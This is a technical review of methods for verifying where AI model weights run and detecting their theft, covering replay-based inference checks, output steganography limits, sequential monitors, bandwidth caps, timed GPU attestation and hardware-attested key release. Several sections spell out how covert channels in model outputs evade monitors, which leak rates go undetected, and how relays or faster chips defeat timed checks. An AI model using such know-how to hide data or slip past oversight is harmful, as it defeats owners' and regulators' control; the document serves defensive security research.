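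The provider still needs the full weights and has to do a full pass, so the trick saves only part of the compute. But an operator who wants to hide where the model runs may not care about saving compute. They could answer users from a hidden cluster, then produce the activation records on the approved chip. Token-DiFR does check that the text follows from the declared model and seed, so it is the better test of whether that model produced the text, although it needs more tokens.

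### Why a correct answer doesn't identify the chip

These methods are meant to ignore differences in hardware. Karvonen and colleagues counted answers from both A100s and H200s as honest, and in the TOPLOC experiments, records made on a 4090 passed verification on an A100, and vice versa. That suits a customer who cares only about the quality of the answers, but a laboratory that has approved a data centre in Frankfurt would see perfect results even if the same weights were running on a cluster in another country.

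Stricter matching wouldn't fix this, because all H100s running the same software round the same way.

A verifier could also compare the number of tokens users receive with the number the approved chips can generate. If those chips can generate at most a billion tokens a day and users receive three billion, other hardware must be generating some of them. This works only if the verifier sees all the answers, and an operator with secret customers would not report the answers sent to them.

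### How outputs could carry the weights

A model has to send out text to be useful, so its operator can't close that channel. Wherever the model could plausibly have continued in more than one way, the choice can carry a little information. A compromised server could use these choices to leak the weights to an accomplice posing as a customer. The answers would read normally, and no memory test would detect the leak.

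Inference verification helps here because a fixed seed removes most of that choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which Roy Rinberg and colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised, turns this idea into a limit on how much can leak. It defines security through a game:

1. The attacker prepares two programs, one inside the compromised server and one outside.
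2. A referee draws a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights.
3. The inside program sees both and produces an answer.
4. A detection rule, called the warden, examines the answer and the seed, and either flags the answer or lets it through.
5. The outside program tries to reconstruct the string from the answer.

The attacker wins only if the warden lets the answer through and the outside program gets every bit right. A good warden keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to that of a blind guess and rarely flags honest answers. In the harder version of the game, the outside program also has the seed.

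The limit comes from counting. If the warden would accept only one token at some position, the attacker has no choice there and can send nothing. If it would accept two, the attacker can send at most one bit. When A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

Σ log₂ |A_t| bits

This holds however the attacker hides the message, so the defender doesn't need to guess the method. In the experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two options, the attacker could send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the attacker could send any token in the vocabulary.

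Rinberg and colleagues estimated the limit for four open models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse. The estimate is for ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues say an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens open.

Commercial services may also be noisier than the test setup Rinberg and colleagues used. When they sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. More branching lets an attacker hide more data in the outputs, so a provider would improve security by making its service more reproducible.

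### A separate server for checking

Rinberg and colleagues propose that a gateway between the users and the model record every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then replays a random sample with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large differences from the recorded answers. Because this server doesn't have to keep up with users, it can run simple, slow code that is easier to inspect, and it can be almost completely cut off from the network.

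The server can check a small random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The same calculation applies to sampling the blocks of a stored file. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, or it could hide data only in the others.

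The attacker also mustn't control the gateway, the records or the seed. These conditions can hold when a laboratory runs the gateway and the verification server itself and suspects only the machines that serve the model. They don't hold when a regulator suspects the laboratory, or when one cloud company runs everything.

Checking also creates another copy of the weights, which the owner has to protect. But the verification server needs to send out very little. If it returned a one-bit verdict on each of a million answers a day, it could leak at most 125 KB a day, so leaking 1 TB would take about 22,000 years.

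### From one day to 200

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and the service sends out 1,000 GB of text a day. If every byte of that text could carry weights, an attacker could copy the whole file in a day. If only 0.5% of that capacity is usable, the attacker gets at most 5 GB a day and needs at least 200 days to copy the file.

The one-day figure assumes the attacker can send text made entirely of weight data, but a simple filter would catch such text because it would look like gibberish. An attacker who had to write readable answers would need more than a day even without verification, so the improvement from verification is probably less than 200-fold.

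The time needed to extract a model also depends on its size and the service's traffic. With the same traffic, an attacker could extract a 70 GB model in 14 days. With ten times the traffic, an attacker could extract the 1 TB model in 20 days. Verification therefore helps most with very large models, and it gives the owner time to notice a theft through other signs.

The warden must also avoid flagging too many honest tokens. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² percent in another, a hundredfold difference. The lower figure, one token in 10,000, is more likely because their results plot the rate in percent. At that rate, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. At one in 100, more than 99% would. Either way, a security team couldn't investigate every flag and would have to combine the evidence somehow. Rinberg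 and colleagues leave the choice of method to each company.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a way to check a model's outputs for hidden weights. Its monitor looks at whole answers, because 41% to 87% of honest ones, depending on the model, contain at least one token that differs from the replay. A mismatch matters less than how clear the verifier's choice of token was, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie between two tokens but rarely reverses a choice with a clear winner.

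The monitor first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches above each of seven levels of clarity. It then keeps a running score for each level, starting at 1. After every answer, it multiplies each score by a factor that is above 1 if the answer contained a mismatch above that level and at most 1 if it didn't. The factors depend on earlier answers and are set so that the scores aren't expected to grow on honest traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

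A score that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The chance that the initial measurements were misleading adds another 0.5%, so the total false-alarm risk is at most 1%. This limit is much more useful than a fixed error rate per token, which guarantees false alarms on a busy service.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm on every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised one on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could imitate normal rounding errors more closely, and the results were much less even:

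| Model | Lowest rate tested (bits per token) | Alarms | Middle rate | Alarms | Highest rate | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 0.0182 | 45.9% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 0.0258 | 100% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% | 0.0238 | 0% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% | 0.0165 | 0% | 0.0304 | 0% |

The monitor did badly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B because their honest answers already contain many mismatches, including some where the choice was clear. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Small rounding differences might cause the mismatches by changing which parts are used, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only four models.

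They also tested the classification rule from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that goes off at the first token in the rule's most serious category. It went off on at least 98% of honest streams for every model and on none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this use, but the test shows that a rule that limits leakage may not work as an alarm.

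The monitor misses only low leak rates. If 1,000 GB of text is about 250 billion tokens, an attacker sending 0.0304 bits per token would need almost three years to steal 1 TB. The theft would take hundreds of billions of answers, so evidence too weak to detect after 250 answers might still add up. But if the hidden traffic keeps mismatches within the rates the monitor has measured for honest operation, the evidence won't grow, however long the theft continues.

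However, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens to leak at the same rate, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. An attacker who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to recover them.

The guarantee against false alarms also depends on measuring the baseline traffic while the server is honest. If an intruder were already there, their effect on the traffic would become part of the baseline. A change in the software or in the kinds of questions users ask could also make the baseline wrong, and the provider would have to measure it again.

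### Limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows a theft whether the thief hides the weights in answers or sends them openly. A device at the edge of the data centre enforces the cap without interpreting the traffic. This works only if the attacker does not control the device and the cap covers every outgoing connection, including those for backups and logs.

The cap can't be lower than the service's own traffic. Sending 1,000 GB a day requires 93 megabits per second on average, and more at busy times. A cap at that average would still let 1 TB of weights out in a day if they replaced all the normal traffic. Caps and verification therefore work better together, because the cap limits the total data sent and verification limits how much of it can be weights. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend letting an answer out only if it matches an incoming request, which prevents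 a compromised server from sending data without being prompted.

Rinberg and colleagues say that Anthropic uses these caps, and Anthropic's own risk report lists one. No other frontier developer appears to have announced such a cap.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the site, not just to each machine. An intruder who controlled 10,000 servers could steal a 1 TB model by sending only 100 MB from each.

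## Running a check on a machine its operator controls

Timed memory tests, fingerprints and puzzles are programs that run on the operator's own machine, unlike a bandwidth cap, which a separate device can enforce. The operator installs the driver, the software that every other program uses to reach the GPU. The operator also administers the host, sets its clock and usually runs the network between the host and the verifier.

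Suppose a verifier supplies a small program that reads how much GPU memory is in use, hashes the weights and returns both results. The operator can alter the program before starting it, or alter the figures that the driver passes to it. Monfared and colleagues point out that a host administrator can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's activity counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. The operator might also not run the program at all. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's hardware protection for virtual machines, notes that without hardware-backed evidence a verifier can't distinguish a correct deployment from a different program that imitates it.

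A reply to a fresh challenge, timed on the verifier's own clock, is harder to fake. In the example, the verifier could rely on the hash if it had chosen a nonce and timed the reply, but it should ignore the memory reading. A program that only reads and reports values, as the Fleet Intelligence agent does on older GPUs, provides no such evidence.

### Four trust settings

The value of a timed test depends on which parts of the machine the verifier can trust. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings. One involves an enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs a program isolated from the operating system and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

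| Setting | What the verifier can rely on | What a timed test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing trusted | Its own clock and the difficulty of the challenge | Signs that some machine within reach holds the data or has spare capacity |
| Enclave on the host only | Challenges and records made inside the enclave | The same signs, measured right beside the GPU |
| Confidential computing on host and GPU | An encrypted channel and reports signed with the vendors' keys | Signs of how much of the GPU is in use, which the reports don't guarantee |
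| Trusted host, untrusted GPU | The whole host, including its driver and clock | Close timing, and rough signs of other work on the GPU |

Monfared and colleagues focus on the case where the verifier trusts nothing, because it is the most general. In this case, the host and the GPU's firmware (its built-in software) may both be altered and working together. A regulator faces this case if it suspects a government-backed operator. Timing can still reveal a busy GPU or data in the wrong memory, but a relay to another machine is hard to rule out.

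*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers monitoring software that runs in an enclave on the host and signs its records with a key held in secure hardware. Such records are hard to falsify, but they may be incomplete because the operator can still run other software that keeps no records. A timed test could reveal some of this unrecorded work, because a GPU busy with it should answer late.

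A trusted host is probably the best place to run a timed test from. It might be a tamper-resistant computer or one that starts only approved software. Its challenges reach the GPU over PCIe in about half a microsecond, and it can monitor everything that crosses that link, so a helper would have to reach the GPU by another route, such as NVLink. A laboratory could approximate this arrangement by placing its own servers in a cloud company's building.

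### A checksum that fills the whole GPU

Software attestation goes further than a memory test: it is meant to establish that the program giving the answers is the one the verifier sent. Instead of a secret key in the chip, it uses side information such as how long the device takes to do a particular computation, as Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues explain in *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (2013). Early versions included SWATT, for small embedded devices, and Pioneer, for Intel's Pentium 4 processor.

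Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, applied the idea to the A100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. Their check works as follows:

1. A verifier program in an enclave on the host copies a "verification function" into 512 KiB of GPU memory. The function's code fills the beginning, and random numbers fill the rest.
2. The enclave sends a fresh challenge for each of the GPU's 108 SMs (its blocks of cores) and starts timing.
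3. Each thread reads a piece of that memory from a place that depends on its checksum so far. It adds the piece to the checksum and keeps shifting and adding numbers until the next piece arrives. It repeats this many times.
4. The GPU combines the threads' checksums into one value and returns it.
5. The enclave checks the value against its own calculation, and the time against a limit.

If an attacker changes the code, the checksum comes out wrong unless the altered program intercepts every read of a changed location. The read locations are unpredictable, so the program would have to inspect every read, which takes time.

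The function is also meant to leave the GPU no spare capacity. It runs 2,048 threads on each SM and gives each thread 32 registers (the fastest storage on a chip), so all 65,536 of the SM's registers are in use. A program that needs another register has to move a value to slower memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out the format and built a tool to generate the code. Their code ran about 230% faster than the version produced by Nvidia's own software. If the verifier had based its time limit on that slower version, an attacker with faster code would have had plenty of time left for tampering.

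### One added instruction

Ivanov and colleagues ran the function 100 times, with 100,000 rounds of the loop in each run. The mean time was 0.4941 seconds and the standard deviation 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds. The loop had 428 instructions. When they added one more that does nothing, the mean rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest time they report, 0.4966 seconds, was over the limit.

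The check is impressively sensitive, but the margin is thin. The fastest altered run exceeded the limit by only 0.2 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the standard deviation. All 100 altered runs were too slow, but the true rate of undetected tampering could still be as high as 3%. If run times follow a normal distribution, honest runs should exceed the limit about 0.6% of the time, and the verifier would repeat the check in those cases. The extra instruction was detectable because every thread executed it 100,000 times. An instruction that ran only once would add far too little time to notice.

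A more serious limitation is that the tested version omits the self-modifying code that the full design uses as a defence. A checksum shows that a correct copy of the code is in memory, but the GPU could be running a different copy. In the full design, the function writes its current checksum into one of its own instructions each round and then executes that instruction, so the result depends on the copy that is running.

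The A100 makes this expensive. It keeps recent instructions in a cache, and it has no command for clearing that cache when the code changes. The only way to make the GPU load the new instruction is to push the old one out with a very long loop. Ivanov and colleagues measured the cost:

| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time for the verifier's own calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.494 s | 99% | 102 s |
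| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-modifying code with an added inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

The first version ran 100,000 rounds and the other two ran 1,000 longer ones, so the GPU times aren't directly comparable. The last column is for the Intel processor that hosted the enclave. An AMD processor was almost five times as fast.

With self-modifying code, a quarter of the GPU's capacity goes unused, though the design was meant to prevent this. The loop also grows to 8,342 instructions. One more instruction would lengthen a 0.131-second run by about 0.012%, or 16 microseconds, and the unused capacity might absorb even that. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the long loop weakens detection, and they report a tampering test only for the version without self-modifying code. Adding an inner loop restores full use of the GPU, but the verifier then needs 39 minutes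 to compute the expected answer, which they consider impractical. They believe GPU makers could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

### From a verified launch to a hash of the weights

Once the GPU has passed, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key. The checksum can serve as a temporary password during this exchange because, for a moment, only the enclave and the GPU running the function are supposed to have the correct value. The GPU also needs random numbers that the operator can't predict. It gets them from races between its cores, the same kind of event that Tee and Happel use as a fingerprint. After the exchange, the verified code accepts only commands that carry proof of the key.

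In the 2022 design, the verified code next hashes the program that the user wants to run:

h = H(r ‖ code)

Here r is a fresh random number from the enclave, ‖ means that the GPU joins the two pieces of data, and H is the standard hash function SHA-256. If h is correct, the verified code starts the program itself, which gives the operator no opportunity to substitute another one. The same step could test for a model:

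h = H(r ‖ weights)

The verified code could return the hash together with proof of the key. The hash would then have to come from the chip that passed the checksum, because a neighbouring chip wouldn't have the key. This could rule out the case where one chip supplies the fingerprint and its neighbour holds the weights, but Ivanov and colleagues didn't build this version.

The verifier would still need to time the hash, because a GPU program finds its data through addresses that the driver sets up, and those addresses can point to host memory. The 2022 design avoids this problem by assuming the driver is honest. SHA-256 also processes data in sequence, so the GPU would have to hash thousands of pieces of the weights in parallel and then combine the results.

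The weights could stay in place during the checksum, since the function needs little memory. But the model would have to stop for about half a second while the function occupied every SM. At one check a minute, the checks would take 0.8% of the chip's time, and users might notice the pauses.

Running a whole language model under SAGE's protection is further off. The neural network that Ivanov and colleagues tested had about 79,000 weights, roughly a millionth of the number in a 70-billion-weight model. SAGE doesn't yet support software libraries that divide their work between the CPU and the GPU. The user's program would also have to keep the GPU fully occupied, because an attacker could use any capacity left free.

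### Remote verifiers and newer chips

*Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, lists the usual assumptions behind software attestation: the device gets no help from others, nobody can speed up the code or split it among processors, and the verifier is at most one network hop away. SAGE depends on similar assumptions.

The check's security also depends on who the attacker is. In the 2022 design, the attacker may have physical access to the server, but not to the inside of the GPU chip. In the conference version, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) assume that the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and aim to stop remote attackers who alter software. These assumptions suit a laboratory worried about intruders on its own servers. The published system does not promise to protect a regulator against an operator the regulator suspects, and each technical assumption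 is harder to defend in that case.

The added instruction caused an average delay of 3.6 milliseconds. An enclave on the same machine as the GPU can measure that, but delays on the public internet vary by more. Delays on corporate networks vary less. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, by Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues (2012), reports detecting altered code on ordinary computers across ten network links, although the alteration slowed the check by only 1.7% on average. For longer distances, *No More Hooks*, by Kovah and Kallenberg, describes using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer, as the timer. Network delays then don't affect the measurement, but the verifier has to trust a hardware key after all.

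SAGE's own enclave requires similar trust. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves of this type. The enclave also needs a clock that the host's administrator can't adjust.

The verifier has to know which GPU is running and know its speed to within less than 0.5%, because the time limit is only 0.5% above the mean. If the chip ran 1% faster than the verifier assumed, it would save more time than the added instruction takes. A laboratory can fix the clock speed on its own servers, but the suspect sets it on a suspect's servers.

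The check assumes that the operator has no faster chip within reach. For a server with several GPUs, Ivanov and colleagues suggest verifying the fastest one first and keeping it under control while checking the others. This doesn't cover GPUs in other servers. A chip 20% faster than the A100 would finish in about 0.41 seconds, leaving 84 milliseconds before the limit, enough for a signal to travel to a site 8,000 km away and back.

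Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the check until the network delay in reaching a faster chip exceeds the time that chip could save. This might exclude a chip on another continent. But if the faster chip is 300 metres away, the delay is about 3 microseconds, and the check would have to finish within 18 microseconds, which is enough for fewer than four of its 100,000 rounds. A remote verifier also needs a longer check, so that a small slowdown adds up to more than the network noise.

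The assumption is safest for the fastest chip on the market and weakens when a faster one is released. Operators have had H100s, H200s and B200s for some time, so the A100 is now a poor candidate for this kind of check. A version for a newer chip would need its own carefully optimised code.

The check assumes that nobody can speed up its code. This assumption doesn't depend on who runs the machine, but it is the hardest to establish. Running at 99% of peak speed shows that the GPU is busy, but a shorter program might still give the same answer. The 2022 paper argued that nobody could optimise the code further because it already ran at peak speed. The conference version is more cautious and refers readers who want provable guarantees to a method by Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo.

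This dispute is older than SAGE. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented attacks on the leading schemes of the time. Armknecht and colleagues later complained that designers' vague discussion of their goals and assumptions limited confidence in their claims, and proposed a formal framework.

Gligor and Woo's method has the device treat its memory as the coefficients of a long polynomial and calculate the polynomial's value at a random point. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, give the formula as

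H(v) = Σ (v_i ⊕ s_i) · xⁱ mod p

where v_i is the i-th word of memory, s_i is a number derived from fresh random values, ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, x is the random point and p is a prime. Gligor and Woo proved a minimum for the time and memory needed to get the right answer, except with a probability of at most 3/p. An attacker can't get below that minimum with cleverer code. However, the proof applies to a simplified model of a computer, and real chips have caches and other features that affect timing.

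Doku and Dinda built what they describe as the first working system of this kind, on a small ARM processor. A separate microcontroller with a steady connection to the device times the check. The system checks 192 KB of fast memory in about 10 seconds, making 500 passes over it, and it almost always detected malware consisting of a single instruction. Ivanov and colleagues named adapting the method to a GPU as future work, but nobody seems to have done it. Doku and Dinda also assume that the verifier physically possesses the device. A regulator would therefore have to install a timing device at the operator's site, and the proof still wouldn't rule out help from a faster machine.

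Another way to counter outside help is to make the answer depend on the individual device. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann, in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (2011), warned that software attestation is generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks, and proposed linking it to physical properties of the hardware. GPU fingerprints could perhaps provide that link for accelerators, if researchers can make them fast and reliable enough.

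### Why software checks are still useful

The usual alternative to a timed check is a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that can use such a key to prove their identity and configuration without requiring anyone to trust the host. On Nvidia's GPUs, this proof depends on a certificate that Nvidia issues, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A government that doesn't trust an American manufacturer may not want to rely on that certificate. A timed check instead requires knowing the chip's speed, which the government can measure on chips it has bought.

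Software checks also work on hardware that is already in use. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, so A100s don't have it, and a software update can't add a secret key to a chip made without one. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for a different software approach, noting that hardware changes take a long time to reach data centres. The system analyses a GPU program's code when it loads, before it runs, so it doesn't depend on precise timing. The analysis still has to run somewhere the operator can't interfere with.

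The other main argument for a software check is that it still offers protection if a hardware key leaks. Anybody with the key can sign false reports, and Doku and Dinda point out that no cryptographic method can then show whether a device is still compromised. But the key wouldn't help an attacker finish a timed computation any sooner. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that when a verifier uses both kinds of attestation, the guarantees hold as long as either is secure.

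That conclusion requires SAGE and Nvidia's confidential computing to fail independently, and SAGE's enclave makes this doubtful. SAGE needs no key from Nvidia, but an outsider has to rely on Intel's keys to know that the enclave is genuine. Nvidia's confidential computing also relies on a protected virtual machine on the host's processor. If someone broke the processor's protection, both checks could fail. A separate timing device connected directly to the server would avoid this, as long as the operator couldn't tamper with it.

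## Hardware attestation and weights that unlock only on approved chips

A timed check gives a verifier evidence about a machine that already has the weights. A model owner can also encrypt the weights before handing them over and withhold the decryption key until a machine presents evidence of its hardware and software. In hardware attestation, the machine's processors provide this evidence by signing reports about their own state with keys that the manufacturers built in. This is the strongest practical way to tie weights to hardware, because an unapproved machine can't run the model from a copy of the encrypted file.

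The method depends on confidential computing, a hardware mode that shields a workload from the host. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), techniques for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for AI models of this size. The chip therefore has to work with decrypted weights, and the owner tries to ensure that they are decrypted only in a protected place. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations.

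### How a machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives a more detailed version for data centres. The main steps are the same:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads the file to the operator's storage. A key server keeps the key.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine on the host's CPU and switches the GPU to confidential mode. The GPU then disables debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could expose the weights.
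3. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The verifier sends a nonce. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report, and the CPU's report also covers the public key.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce. It compares the software measurements (hashes of the software that started) with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over.
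6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU through an encrypted channel.

Step 5 defends against relay attacks, which are a serious problem for memory tests. An operator at an unapproved site can forward the challenge to an approved machine and receive a valid report, but can't use the key that comes back, because only the approved machine has the private key that decrypts it.

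The GPU's report isn't enough by itself, because the CPU's protected machine has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted channel between them (Intel, 2026). Intel's attestation service therefore checks the CPU's and GPU's reports in one request, verifying the CPU's itself and sending the GPU's to Nvidia's service. On the GPU, hardware firewalls keep the host out of a protected region of memory, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*.

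### From any genuine chip to a list of chips

A sample report that Intel publishes for two Blackwell GPUs contains most of what an owner needs to decide who gets the key.

| Entry in the report | Rule the owner could set | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Must match the one just sent | Reusing an old report |
| Signature and certificate | Must be valid and not revoked | Forging a report |
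| Hardware model | Must be the approved type | Substituting a different type of chip |
| Driver and firmware measurements | Must match the maker's reference values | Running altered low-level software |
| Debugging status | Must be disabled | Reading memory through debugging tools |
| Device identifier | Must be on the owner's list | Using another genuine chip of the same type |

Any genuine chip in the right state satisfies the first five rules. The last rule uses attestation to restrict where a model may run. Suppose the laboratory with weights in Frankfurt has approved 512 GPUs there and recorded their identifiers. If the operator copies the encrypted file to H100s in another country, those chips can produce valid reports, but the key server refuses them because their identifiers aren't on the list.

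Intel's service lets customers write their own rules about each GPU's entries. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the laboratory would need 64 requests for the whole site. It would also have to update its list of chip identifiers whenever a chip failed. Someone the laboratory trusts should record the identifiers on site, because an operator who supplied the list could include chips in another country from the start.

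OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for GPUs with unique cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. In the fullest form of the proposal, only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the weights. OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as a young technology whose success was "far from given".

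It is hard to tell from public documents how far OpenAI has got. Its job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that works on key management and confidential computing for GPUs. In its security principles for government partnerships, the company promises "hardware-backed security" and links to the 2024 proposal. It doesn't specify in either document whether it now encrypts weights for individual GPUs.

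Other companies are working on similar systems. Anthropic describes confidential inference as part of its effort to secure its weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses Intel's service to check them. The post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027. Companies mostly advertise these services as protecting users' data, but the same technology can protect weights.

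### Who holds the key

Whoever can change the key server's rules can decrypt the weights, so it matters where the server is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model owner. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could find the encrypted weights in storage and edit the rules for releasing the key to grant themselves access. The cloud company could in principle do the same, so this arrangement doesn't protect an owner who doesn't trust the company.

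The owner can instead run a key server on its own hardware. This removes the cloud company's access, but the owner must build a secure server and write software that checks attestation reports. A mistake in checking signatures could let a malicious program pass as the approved one.

In the third option, the key server runs inside the protected environment, which generates the key and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. This setup is awkward in practice because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage and would have to stay on to keep the key.

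For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging its use. A complete log would show the owner every machine that had ever received the key, which is about as close as the owner can get to counting usable copies.

The owner also needs to remove flawed versions from the list of approved software. If the owner finds a flaw in an old version of the serving program but leaves that version on the list, an attacker can start it, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

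Removing a machine from the list doesn't stop it if it is already running, because attestation is typically a single event at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. To be able to withdraw permission, an owner could have the serving program renew its approval every hour and erase the weights if the key server refuses. The operator couldn't remove that instruction without changing the program's measurement.

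### Putting the weights into the report

An attestation report normally covers the software present when the machine starts, but not the weights, which are loaded later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in confidential machines, covers the weights with a hash tree. A chip could use the same kind of commitment to prove that it holds particular blocks of a file.

Tinfoil splits the weights into 4 KB blocks and computes the tree's top hash. It passes that hash to the operating system as a start-up setting, which the hardware includes in its measurement. Whenever the serving program reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the top hash and returns an error if it doesn't match. The attestation report therefore shows that this machine can't load any other weights from that disk, even though the hardware took the measurement before the machine loaded the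 weights.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the storage needed, of which 0.78% is a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block and the rest is the upper levels. In Tinfoil's tests, building the image for a 554 GB model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and loading weights that the machine hadn't recently read took about 80% longer with the checks. Once loaded, the model runs at full speed because nothing checks the weights in GPU memory.

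This also helps a regulator check for a model without holding a copy of it, a problem that memory tests don't solve. The regulator needs only the 32-byte top hash to recognise the weights in a report. Anyone can recompute the hash of a public model, but if the model is secret, somebody with access to the weights still has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model the regulator cares about. The owner can also encrypt the disk and give the key only to the attested machine.

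The attestation report can also cover the model's outputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on an Intel CPU and an H100, that measures an operation's model, inputs and outputs. The system then adds the GPU's evidence, and the CPU's hardware signs the result. The overhead was under 11% for common operations.

Replaying an answer can't show which chip produced it. If each answer came with signed evidence, the Frankfurt laboratory could check which attested machine produced the answer. The operator could still send other customers answers without evidence, but it would need a decrypted copy of the weights to produce them on unapproved chips.

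### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured how much confidential mode slows a 397-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5, on a server with its B300 chips. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5%, depending on how many requests the server handled at once. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it fell by 1.0% to 3.6%.

The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only 2 of its 14 test settings reached that level, and the average loss was about 3.9%. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would need roughly 40 more to do the same work. That seems a modest expense if the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Most of the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and the loss is greater for many small pieces of work than for a few large ones.

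The number of chips that confidential mode can cover is a harder limit for the largest models. On Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers, it can cover up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them. Eight B200s have roughly 1.5 TB of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need more than one server, and the owner would have to protect the network between servers separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of links between accelerators out of their design.

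### What a valid report leaves open

Encrypting a model's weights does not protect unencrypted copies made earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that insecure backups could defeat the scheme. If a laboratory trained its model on ordinary machines, the weights existed there unencrypted, and a single copy left on a training server is enough to run the model. The owner can destroy those copies after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside protected hardware from the start. A thief can also keep an encrypted copy and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to be broken.

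Attestation protects a laboratory against a cloud company much better than it protects a regulator against a laboratory, because the laboratory has the original weights and usually controls the key server. It could pass every check in Frankfurt while running an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

Intel's sample report includes a device identifier but not the chip's location. If the operator moved all 512 GPUs to another country, the same chips would sign the same kind of report and receive the key. The laboratory would have to add a separate location check, such as timing a signed reply, though network delays limit its accuracy.

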